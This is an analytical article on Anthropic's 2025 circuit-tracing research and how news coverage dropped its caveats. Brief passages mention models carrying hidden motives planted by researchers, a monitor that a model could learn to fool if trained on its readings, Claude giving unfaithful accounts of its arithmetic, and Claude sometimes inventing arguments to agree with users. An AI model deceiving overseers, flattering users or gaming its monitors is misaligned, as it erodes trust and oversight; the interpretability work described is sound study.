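# Press and public reception of Anthropic's 2025 claims about tracing a language model's thoughts

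## The two papers of March 2025 and how their method works

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, published two long research papers and a shorter post for general readers, all about what happens inside a language model as it produces text. Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model it had released in October 2024. News outlets reported the findings, and an argument followed over what they prove about language models.

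The methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a way to trace which parts of a model's internal activity led to which others. The case-study paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a series of short investigations. Both papers have the same 27 authors. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) announced the papers and retold the most striking cases in plain words.

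Both papers appeared without journal review on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website that Anthropic's own researchers run. Ameisen and colleagues thank 35 people for comments on a draft, including outsiders such as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda, who does similar research at Google DeepMind. But the researchers chose these readers themselves, without an independent editor. The acknowledgements also credit Anthropic's communications team with supporting "public scientific communication" of the work.

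Three of the findings concern planning, arithmetic and language. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, candidates for the last word, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active inside it before it begins the second line, and they affect how it writes that line. When it adds 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the sum on one path and works out the last digit on another, but if someone asks how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1. That explanation is not "faithful", a common term in the field for a model's account of its reasoning that matches what happened inside it. When Claude gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it relies largely on the same internal concepts and adds the language separately.

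### Guessing the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train the model to predict the next token by feeding it an enormous amount of text and adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts well. To write, the model uses the same skill to give each possible next token a probability. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

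That describes the task but not how the model does it. Lindsey and colleagues use the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as their introductory example, and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Austin". The model might be repeating a very similar sentence from its training, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The output is the same either way, so nobody can tell which happened by reading it.

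### Building a version that people can read

A prompt passes through a stack of layers inside the model. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, for instance from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Between them are layers of artificial neurons, small units that respond more or less strongly and process the information at each token. Trying to understand the model by checking what each neuron responds to tends to work badly, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that models have more concepts to represent than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

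The researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that they can match to recognisable concepts such as "rabbit" or "Texas". To find features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained a second, more readable model, called a replacement model, that imitates the original's layers of neurons. The training balanced reproducing the neurons' output as closely as possible against keeping very few features active at any moment. Having few active features makes the replacement model readable. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

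The replacement model learns its features without labels, so researchers name each one after looking at the passages of text on which it responds most strongly. This takes judgement and sometimes goes wrong. Ameisen and colleagues admit to "numerous mistakes" with the arithmetic features. They thought one feature marked sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They caught the error because they could check all 10,000 cases of two-digit addition, but no such check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

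The imitation is also imperfect. On the researchers' normalised measure, the replacement model's output was off by about 22 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a smaller research model, the replacement, running on its own, chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

For each prompt, the researchers measure the difference between the two models and add it back in as error nodes, so that the corrected model gives exactly the original's answer. Because the correction produces this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. No one can interpret an error node or trace it further back. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not find out where the refusal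 came from.

The method has no readable replacement for the attention layers. The researchers record the original model's attention pattern on the prompt and treat it as given. They can then see that information moved from one token to another but not why, which is sometimes the main thing that needs explaining. For example, when asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, the model picks the option with 1945. The trace leads back to a feature that marks this option as correct, but it doesn't show how the model determined the date. Ameisen and colleagues say they met many cases in which this gap made their results "essentially useless".

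Ameisen and colleagues found raw neurons clearly worse than the replacement model, though they expected neurons to yield some insight. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann traced a model's computation through its own neurons and got results about as compact and accurate as those from learned features. They also reproduced one of the March 2025 case studies this way. This gives the original findings modest support, since it suggests that at least one of them does not depend on Anthropic's replacement model.

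### From the graph to the experiment

The researchers use the patched replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, for one prompt. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the weight of the connection. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph by removing whatever contributes little to the output. Their default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

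In the last step, the researchers manually group features with related meanings and similar roles into named boxes. For the Dallas prompt, one of the features in the "Texas" box responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas. That detail doesn't matter to the question, so they treat the feature as one more sign of Texas. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person can usually get the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, and needs more time to check it.

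In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together activate "say Austin" features, and the model answers "Austin".

All of this describes the replacement model. To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku itself works that way, the researchers ran interventions, experiments in which they suppressed or added a feature in the original model and recorded how the output changed. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring any results, so they could not change them afterward to fit the outcome. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

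In the experiment that people remember, the researchers swapped one state for another inside the model. They ran a matching prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a model that only repeated a stored sentence about Dallas would have no "Texas" step to change. The same method worked with places that are not US states, though some of them needed a stronger intervention.

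The graph in the case-study paper also shows direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call this a "shortcut" and conclude that the two-step reasoning is genuine and coexists with it. Anthropic left the shortcut out of its company post and wrote that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", which presents the two routes as alternatives. The change is small, but Anthropic made it before any journalist had covered the work.

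Ameisen and colleagues call the validation from these interventions "very coarse". They usually alter several features at once, and they try different layers and keep the one with the largest effect. The technique also guarantees some of the changes it produces in other features, so those changes confirm nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

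Other groups have been able to try the method since 29 May 2025, when Anthropic released a version of it for public use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. In a joint review of August 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report finding both the Texas step and the shortcut from the Dallas example in Gemma 2, a small model that Google lets anyone download.

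A year later, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran a larger test in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They gave the same Gemma model 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Another language model did the grouping, at a cost of about five cents a graph. It recovered the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs, and the researchers found it in two of the other three when they checked by eye. Suppressing the middle step made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. These results are not direct evidence about Claude, but they make it hard to dismiss the Dallas case as a lucky find.

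### The cautions in the papers

Both papers contain many hedges, or statements that limit a claim, for example to some cases, one model or an imperfect method. It helps to know their exact wording before asking how many reached the public, because a news report that leaves them out can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they add that the share is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure is a rough count of prompts based on their own judgment, not a measure of how much of Claude they understand or how often their findings are right. They say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Readers of articles saying that scientists can now watch an AI think would probably want to know that the researchers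 lacked a satisfying account for about three prompts in four.

The published examples all come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect that similar mechanisms are at work elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. They also call their selection "undoubtedly a biased sample", because their tools can detect only some mechanisms. If Claude does something mainly through attention, for example, the method will tend to miss it, however common it is. The case studies therefore support claims about one model on particular prompts, whereas "Claude plans ahead" in a news report reads like a general rule about a product, and "AI plans ahead" like one about a technology. Where the researchers also ran an experiment on many prompts, its result is a better guide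 to how general the finding is than the example in the headline.

In their August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe each graph as an "execution trace" rather than a general algorithm, because it covers a single prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Lindsey and colleagues say that because a graph describes the replacement model, it cannot establish conclusions about Claude 3.5 Haiku with certainty. It supplies hypotheses, which the interventions then test. Judging by the methods paper's figures, these hypotheses are decent but far from reliable. The influence that a graph assigns to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement) with the effect of actually removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after an intervention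 but much less accurate many layers after it.

It therefore matters whether a reported claim rests on an arrow or on an experiment. The Texas step is supported by an experiment in which the answer switched to "Sacramento". The arrows for the shortcut are, on their own, a hypothesis. Articles seldom need this much detail, but words like "saw" or "observed" suggest that the researchers looked directly into Claude, when they were looking at an imitation of it. An empty graph calls for the same care. In another case study, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the graph showed no sign of any calculation. Lindsey and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a calculation that their method fails to detect.

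Last, the papers' stories are simpler than the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that they often present "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" of what they found, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own examples "necessarily simplified stories". The replacement model approximates Claude, pruning removes most of the graph, a person sorts the rest into boxes, and the paper describes the boxes in prose. The company post shortens that prose, and a journalist shortens the post. Many readers then learn of the finding from a secondary report, a news item based mainly on another outlet's report instead of on the papers or interviews. When an article and the paper disagree, someone other than the journalist may therefore have introduced the difference, as the missing shortcut in the Dallas example shows.

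Anthropic published the interactive graphs alongside the case studies, so readers can partly trace the findings back to the evidence behind them. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes some time to learn, and that even these graphs, though much more detailed than the case studies, simplify the model.

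## Which cautions survived from the papers to the news reports

The papers are long and technical, so most people who heard about the findings probably learned of them from something shorter. The cautions they saw depended on which ones Anthropic repeated in its announcement, and on what journalists took from the announcement, the papers or conversations with the researchers.

### The route of publication

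Anthropic released both papers on Thursday, 27 March 2025, along with the company post and a thread on X. The post was the easiest of these to work from. It had three findings near the top, then one paragraph on the limits of the method, then a "short tour" of the most striking cases, with diagrams that other sites could reprint. In the paragraph on limits, Anthropic acknowledged that the method captures only a fraction of the computation inside Claude, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may be artifacts of the tools rather than things the model does. The company added that understanding the result takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

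Several outlets published detailed reports the same day. Fortune's *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025), stamped 1:00 p.m. Eastern time, quoted Joshua Batson, one of the researchers. For TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo interviewed Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who led the research. VentureBeat, a technology news site, advertised an "exclusive interview" with Batson, who had also talked to Fortune and MIT Technology Review. It would be hard to read two papers of this length, interview the researchers and write a detailed article in a few hours, so Anthropic probably gave these reporters the material in advance, though none of them mentions it.

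The wording of the articles gives some idea of which sources the reporters used. Kahn quoted Batson as saying that the techniques "reveal no evidence at all" of a calculation Claude claimed to have run. Nearly the same sentence is in the company post, so some of what reads like interview material may have come from there. Perrigo quoted the post's paragraph on limits. VentureBeat quoted both the post and the case-study paper, so its reporter had at least some of the paper's text.

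The AI news site The Decoder published *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*. The article has no interview, follows the company post closely and reprints two of its diagrams, but it attributes several findings with phrases such as "according to Anthropic".

The secondary reports that followed in TechSpot and PC Gamer both drew on MIT Technology Review's interview with Batson. PC Gamer's article, *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, appeared about a week after the announcement and also took two passages from the company post. TechSpot credited the interview to "MIT", which a reader could easily take to mean the university and not the magazine. A writer who works from another journalist's selection will miss any caution it left out unless they go back to the papers or the post.

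The trade press was still covering the story three weeks later. On 18 April, the site Campus Technology published *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025). THE Journal's *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025) opens with the same text, except that Anthropic has "introduced" its tools rather than "unveiled" them.

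Waters also printed two quotations from Anthropic whose wording is not in the company's post, although he attributed one of them to "a blog post". One describes the company's work as "dissecting artificial neurons". The other is "This is high-risk, high-reward work", whereas in the post Anthropic calls interpretability one of the "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". Anthropic could have supplied these lines separately, but they read like paraphrases that somebody put in quotation marks. The post's estimate of a few hours per prompt appears in his article only as a remark that mapping even simple prompts is "painstaking".

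### What each report kept

The table shows whether seven cautions from the papers appear in the post and in six news reports. "Yes" means a reader would learn of the limit, and "partly" means the wording is vague or something else in the article undercuts it.

| Caution in the papers | Anthropic's post | Kahn, Fortune | Perrigo, TIME | VentureBeat | The Decoder | PC Gamer | TechSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
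| Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Published cases are chosen successes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Researchers traced an imitation of Claude | Partly: possible "artifacts" of the tools | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Method sees only a fraction of the computation | Yes | Partly: other neurons may matter | Yes | Yes | Partly: "limited view" | Partly: "some parts" | Partly: "in part" |
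| Hours of work per prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: "labor-intensive" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attention unexplained | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| One model studied | Partly: names Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly writes "Claude" | Partly: names it, then adds "probably most other LLMs" | No: "Claude", without the version | Partly: names it once, in a quotation | Yes | Partly: names it, then writes of "these LLMs" | Partly: names it, then writes of "LLMs" |

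None of the six reports includes the quarter-of-prompts figure, though Lindsey and colleagues give it near the start of the case-study paper, in a note on their approach, where a reporter who opened the paper could easily find it. Four of the reports explicitly mention the hours of work, and a fifth report mentions them more vaguely.

A reader who knows only that each prompt takes hours to analyze will probably conclude that a bigger team or some automation would solve the problem. Anthropic did add in its post that the method itself must improve before it can handle longer texts, but it did not say that the researchers had tried many prompts and found no satisfying account of most of them.

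The number of hours also changed between the paper and the news reports. Lindsey and colleagues put it at one to two where the method works, and say key mechanisms are sometimes visible in under ten minutes. The figure became "a few hours" in the company post, "several hours" in Fortune and just "hours" in TechSpot. The change is harmless and makes the method look slightly worse than it does in the paper. The condition that the method has to work was already missing from the company post.

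Anthropic's post could mislead readers about how its examples were chosen. It described the tasks studied as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". In context this means that each task stands for a kind of behaviour, but it is easy to read as a claim that the results are typical, and Lindsey and colleagues call their sample biased. No reporter asked whether the examples were typical. The coverage therefore made hallucination, jailbreaks and arithmetic look like a survey of Claude, when they were the cases where the tools had found something.

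Perrigo and VentureBeat both quoted Anthropic's statement that its method captures a fraction of the computation, but they left out the second half of the sentence, which warned that the mechanisms the researchers do see may include artifacts. The omitted warning is the more serious admission, because it means that parts of the findings may be wrong as well as incomplete. It is also the closest Anthropic's post came to disclosing that the researchers had traced an imitation of the model.

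Of the news reports, Fortune's gave the best account of the method's limits. Kahn explained that the researchers had trained "an entirely different model" and that the result was only an approximation of what happens inside Claude. He also reported that the technique misses attention, briefly explained what attention is, and noted that it may play a critical role. None of this is in the company post, so he must have got it from the papers or from Batson. But he weakened the definite statement that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, writing that there "may be" neurons outside the traced circuits. He also wrote that the researchers had resolved key questions about how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" work, although they had studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and, in the methods paper, one small research model.

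In TIME, Perrigo quoted the limits on computation and hours, and helpfully added that there is much inside Claude into which the researchers "still have zero visibility". Earlier in the article he had written that the tool let them see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active, and that in a digital network "every computational step is laid bare". This is true of the model's raw numbers, which researchers can record without error, but not of the features, which come from an imperfect imitation of the model. A reader could reasonably finish the article unsure whether the researchers see everything or very little.

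Most of the writers also left the limits until late, in the last paragraphs of Fortune's and TechSpot's articles and close to the end of TIME's, VentureBeat's and PC Gamer's. Only The Decoder put one in its opening sentence, writing that the tool offers "a limited view" of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The phrase is vague, and the article mentions no other limit on the method, but it reaches people who read only the first sentence. The Decoder was also the only one of the six to name the model and make claims only about Claude.

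### A lost adverb and a lost warning

Some cautions disappeared even when the writer consulted the paper. Lindsey and colleagues introduce attribution graphs as a tool that lets them "partially trace" the steps between a prompt and an answer. The software developer Simon Willison, who linked to the papers on his blog, quoted that sentence starting at "trace", which left out "partially". The journalist Mathew Ingram also dropped the word when he paraphrased the sentence in an essay. But he explained that researchers use the graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test with experiments, and none of the six reports in the table includes this. Two months later, Anthropic put "(partially)" inside the definition itself, where it is harder to omit.

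A warning about safety survived less well in the news reports. Much of the public interest in this research comes from the hope that it could show whether an AI system is deceiving people. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about that, but they warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are. They see "a very significant likelihood" that the present method would miss the computation that matters for safety. They write that finding no problem in a model would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

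In its post, Anthropic wrote that tracing a model's reasoning "opens up new possibilities for auditing AI systems" and that the methods might help "with future refinement", a much milder hedge than the paper's. Kahn repeated the line about new possibilities almost word for word but left out the hedge. VentureBeat reported near the top of its article that the approach could allow researchers to audit systems for hidden safety issues. Waters called the tools "especially promising" for catching a model that is reasoning toward a harmful or deceptive outcome. In TIME, Perrigo was more careful, describing Olah's goals as hopes and quoting his condition, "if we could succeed". None of them reported that a clean result from the tool would prove little, which a company or regulator would most need to know before relying on such audits.

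### Why the post mattered so much

Reporters mostly repeated the limits that Anthropic stated in its post and left out the rest. The post states two of the table's limits outright, that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that interpreting the results takes hours of work. The six reports included these limits, at least loosely, in eleven of twelve possible cases. The post omitted or only hinted at the other four, which are that the method gave useful results on about a quarter of prompts, that the published examples were chosen from the successes, that the tracing was done on an imitation of the model, and that the method doesn't explain attention. The reports included these in two of twenty-four possible cases, both in Fortune.

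How easy a caution was to explain surely affected whether reporters kept it, since the artifacts clause was in the post and almost nobody used it. But ease seems to be only part of the explanation. "About a quarter of the prompts" is at least as easy to understand as "a few hours", and arguably makes better copy, yet only "a few hours" was in the post. Attention, the hardest of the seven limits to explain, did reach the public through Kahn. Some reporters may have seen the quarter figure and thought it too rough to print, but it is less likely that all of them did.

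Interviews could have filled the gaps, and they probably did at Fortune, but they also led to less cautious claims. Batson told Kahn that within a year or two researchers would know more about how these models think than about how people think, a much bolder claim than anything in the list of limitations he and his colleagues had just published.

### What research on press releases has found

The same dependence appears in health news, where researchers have measured it on a much larger scale. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared all 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that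 went beyond the article's, claims of cause and effect based only on correlations, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
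| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio in the last column compares the odds of an exaggerated news story after an exaggerated press release with the odds after a sober one. The estimates are rough, and the 56 could plausibly be anything from 15 to 211, but all three are well above 1. The fourth column shows that journalists added exaggerations of their own, but most of the exaggeration Sumner and colleagues found was already in universities' press releases about their own research. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage. Of the press releases that overstated a cause, 57 per cent led to at least one news story, against 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

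Anthropic's case is mostly about missing caveats, which a follow-up study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), addresses more directly. It added 534 press releases from leading journals, for a total of 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. Only about one press release in seven had a caveat for its advice, and about the same share had one for its causal claims. When a press release did have a caveat, the odds of finding one in the news were about nine and a half times higher.

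Sumner and colleagues found no evidence for press officers' common worry that caveats put journalists off. Among press releases that gave advice, 48 per cent of those with a caveat led to news, compared with 56 per cent of those without. Only 29 releases had caveated advice, so the sample is too small to rule out a modest reduction in coverage. Among university press releases that made causal claims, 69 per cent of those with caveats led to news, compared with 51 per cent of those without.

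These studies are retrospective, so they can't prove that a caveat in a press release causes the caveat in the news; a careful researcher might both write a careful press release and give careful interviews. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) therefore used a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. The trial tested two interventions, separately and together: matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, and adding an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer causal overstatements in press releases after the 2014 study, though the timing doesn't show that the study was the reason.

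The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. The health studies measured press releases against peer-reviewed articles, and no journal had reviewed Anthropic's papers. The health caveats also limit a single claim, such as whether wine causes a disease, whereas "a quarter of the prompts" limits a whole method. The Anthropic sample is also much smaller, with one company post and six news reports compared with 1,250 stories. Anthropic did fairly well by the standard of the press releases in those studies, since it gave a full paragraph to limits and most of them had no caveat. Still, if health news is any guide, a sentence with the quarter figure would probably have appeared in some of the reports and reduced the attention the company received little or not at all.

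### The same gap in 2026

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, another method for reading Claude's internal states. One model describes a snapshot of Claude's internal activity in a paragraph of English, and a second model tries to rebuild the snapshot from that paragraph alone. Training pushes the models towards paragraphs that allow an accurate rebuild. Anyone can read the output, unlike an attribution graph.

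Dubach argues in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Anthropic's press release skipped three problems that the researchers acknowledge in their paper. One is that the paragraphs sound like an inner monologue partly because Anthropic started the training with examples by another of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, which it had prompted to imagine what a language model might be processing.

Another problem concerns a test in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive researchers had trained into a model. Agents with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and agents without it less than 3 per cent. By Dubach's account, Anthropic led with this four- to fivefold gain. But the comparison holds only if the agents can't see the model's training data. When they can, a plain keyword search beats every other tool. Finally, Dubach argues that the readings can be trusted only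 as long as nobody trains Claude on them. If a developer rewarded the model for harmless-looking paragraphs, it could learn to produce them whatever it was doing.

Some of these omissions are more serious than others. Dubach grants that people who audit commercial models usually can't search the training data, so the comparison Anthropic chose is closer to real conditions than the complaint suggests. The warning about training on the readings concerns a future misuse and doesn't weaken the published results. The point about the voice is the strongest, because it affects how every reader will understand every paragraph the method produces. It also resembles the 2025 omission, when Anthropic's post did not mention that the researchers had traced an imitation of the model. In both cases, someone who read only the announcement would not know how much of what it described came from the method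 itself.

A reporter can sometimes get a missing caveat by asking for it. Later in 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found a space inside Claude holding words that influence the model's reasoning without appearing in its answers, and it compared this to how some neuroscientists think the brain keeps track of conscious thoughts. The Algorithm, MIT Technology Review's weekly AI newsletter, asked the company how seriously to take the comparison. Anthropic replied that the analogy had helped it design experiments, but that language models and the human brain differ in important ways and it did not mean to claim "a perfect correspondence".

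## The reports that the model plans its rhymes

Reporters seem to have liked the rhyming couplet best of the case studies. Perrigo opened his TIME article with it, The Decoder put it in its headline, and IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* began with the news that Claude "thinks ahead to make it rhyme". Readers can follow the example without mathematics, and it seems to contradict what many people have heard about chatbots, that they only guess the next word.

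### The couplet experiment

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the start of a couplet, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise the second line without choosing an ending in advance. They thought features for the rhyme and the meaning would combine to favour "rabbit" only at the last word.

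Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" and traced it backwards. An important part of it led to the line break after "grab it". The model treats a line break as a token, so it has internal activity there before it has written any of the second line. The sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which had activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then contributed to the model's choice of the line's last word.

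The researchers then tested this on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also tried the "green" intervention at each of the other tokens in turn, and it had an effect only at the line break.

A model could keep a few possible rhymes ready and write the line without regard to them, which would not quite be planning. The researchers therefore drew another graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. In it, the same "rabbit" features activated features that respond just before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose different words at that point, which led towards "habit". So the possible ending affected how the model wrote the middle of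 the line.

Finally, to check that the carrot couplet was not a fluke, they took a random sample of 25 poems and added either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature. The model ended its line with the planted word in 70 per cent of cases, though one of the "rabbit" successes they print ends in "hare". Some of the printed successes are rather good. A first line about moonlight, which normally led to "the peaceful night", led instead to a path lit for "a lone white rabbit". In others the word looks stuck on the end, as when a couplet about a bot named Claude finishes with "who tried to be helpful and green".

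The 70 per cent figure is the share of lines that ended with the planted word. Lindsey and colleagues give no matching figure for how often the rest of the line adapted to that word, which is the harder and more interesting part of the claim.

### Planned words in about half of the poems

In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues add that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They write that Claude may not always plan, or that it may have planned a word for which their replacement model had no feature.

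The accuracy of the news reports depends on which of these two explanations is right. If the tool missed half of the plans, "Claude plans its rhymes" is about right. If Claude improvises half of the time, the sentence describes only one of two ways in which it writes couplets. The researchers could not tell which was true, and they used the word "often" in the main text.

The 70 per cent figure measures how reliably Claude follows a plan that a researcher has planted. It does not show how often Claude makes plans of its own, since a model could follow nearly every planted plan and still seldom make one itself.

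### How the claim grew

Anthropic's post has neither the footnote nor the word "often". The table shows how each version describes who plans, how often, and what the finding means for next-word prediction.

| Version | Who plans | How often | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Often", with planned words found in about half of the poems | Models learn to predict the next word, yet this one shows a planning mechanism |
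| Anthropic's post | Claude, then "models" | "Will plan" | Models are "trained to output one word at a time" but may think further ahead to do so |
| Perrigo, TIME | Claude | No limit given | The finding contradicts the view that models "only predict the next word" |
| VentureBeat | "These models" | "Probably happening all over the place" (Batson) | Not mentioned |
| The Decoder | Claude | No limit given | Planning "rather than simple word-by-word prediction" |
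| TechSpot | LLMs, which "might have more foresight" | No limit given | LLMs "don't always just predict one word after another" |
| PC Gamer | "These LLMs" | No limit given | LLMs do not work by "merely predicting the next word" |

Anthropic qualified the other two main findings in its post. It wrote that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a space shared between languages, and that "on occasion" it makes up an argument to agree with the user. But it stated the planning finding without a qualifier, writing that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". "Will" can describe a habit, as in "she will read for hours", so the sentence isn't strictly false. But readers wouldn't guess from it that the researchers had found planned words in only half of the poems.

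The post also left out the test on 25 poems, and none of the five news reports in the table mentions it. This made the evidence look weaker than it was. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one reader of Anthropic's post complained that the company had "made zero effort to reproduce this experiment". That was a fair inference from the post, but it was wrong because the paper includes the 25-poem test.

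The claim also spread from one model to language models in general. Anthropic started this in its own post, where the sentence that calls the couplet "powerful evidence" goes on to say what "models" may do. VentureBeat wrote that the research shows "these models" plan ahead when writing poetry. Batson then gave the site his opinion that this was "probably happening all over the place", and said that even before the research he would have guessed that the model thinks ahead in various contexts. He seems to have meant other kinds of text more than other companies' models, but few readers would have noticed the difference in an article about language models in general.

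TechSpot and PC Gamer both drew conclusions about LLMs in general, though TechSpot hedged with "suggests" and "might". The Decoder wrote only about Claude but made a different mistake, saying that altering the target word yields "an entirely different poem". In the experiment, only the second line changed.

TIME gave readers the best idea of why the researchers believed that the model plans its rhymes. Perrigo described two interventions. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended in "jaguar", and when they suppressed only "rabbit", it ended in "habit". Comparing the two separates the sound the model was aiming for from the word it had picked to make that sound. VentureBeat, TechSpot and PC Gamer described no experiment on the poem, so their readers had to take the planning on trust.

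### Planning by a model that predicts the next token

The change in the last column of the table is the more serious one. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude plans while it predicts tokens. PC Gamer wrote under its headline that LLMs "don't just predict the next word", and later in the article called this a discovery that overturns a widespread assumption.

PC Gamer is right about Claude on some poems if "merely" means "with no regard to anything beyond the next word". But many readers will have taken the sentence to mean that the model does something other than predict tokens. TechSpot's "don't always" almost forces that reading, since it wrongly suggests that the model sometimes switches to another way of writing. Lindsey and colleagues produced the rabbit line by taking the most likely next token at every step, from "His" to "rabbit", yet reporters held it up as proof that Claude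 does more than predict the next word.

The planning happens inside the model's next-token predictions. The "rabbit" features at the line break make "like" more probable in the middle of the next line and "rabbit" more probable at the end. The researchers measured the plan by recording how the probability of the last word changed when they intervened. PC Gamer's description of Claude choosing the last word first and then filling in the rest is also slightly inaccurate, since the model writes from left to right and never goes back.

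A Hacker News commenter objected that a language model cannot plan because it has "nowhere to put a plan" and no memory once it has put out a token. The couplet experiment contradicts this. The model processes the text so far at every step, and its computations at earlier tokens do not depend on later ones. The "rabbit" features at the line break are therefore available at every later step, and the attention layers can carry their information forward to whichever word the model is writing. That is why the researchers could change the end of the line by intervening several words earlier.

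Chris Olah, who had led the research, joined the same discussion on Hacker News. Another commenter had complained that Anthropic was wrong to describe models as trained on one word at a time, because developers go on to train every commercial chatbot with rewards for whole answers. Olah replied that "just predicting the next word" conflates how a model produces text with what its training rewards. The model still produces text one word at a time. Training at first rewards it for assigning a high probability to the right next word, and later for something different. He conceded that in a strict sense the finished models are no longer pure next-word predictors.

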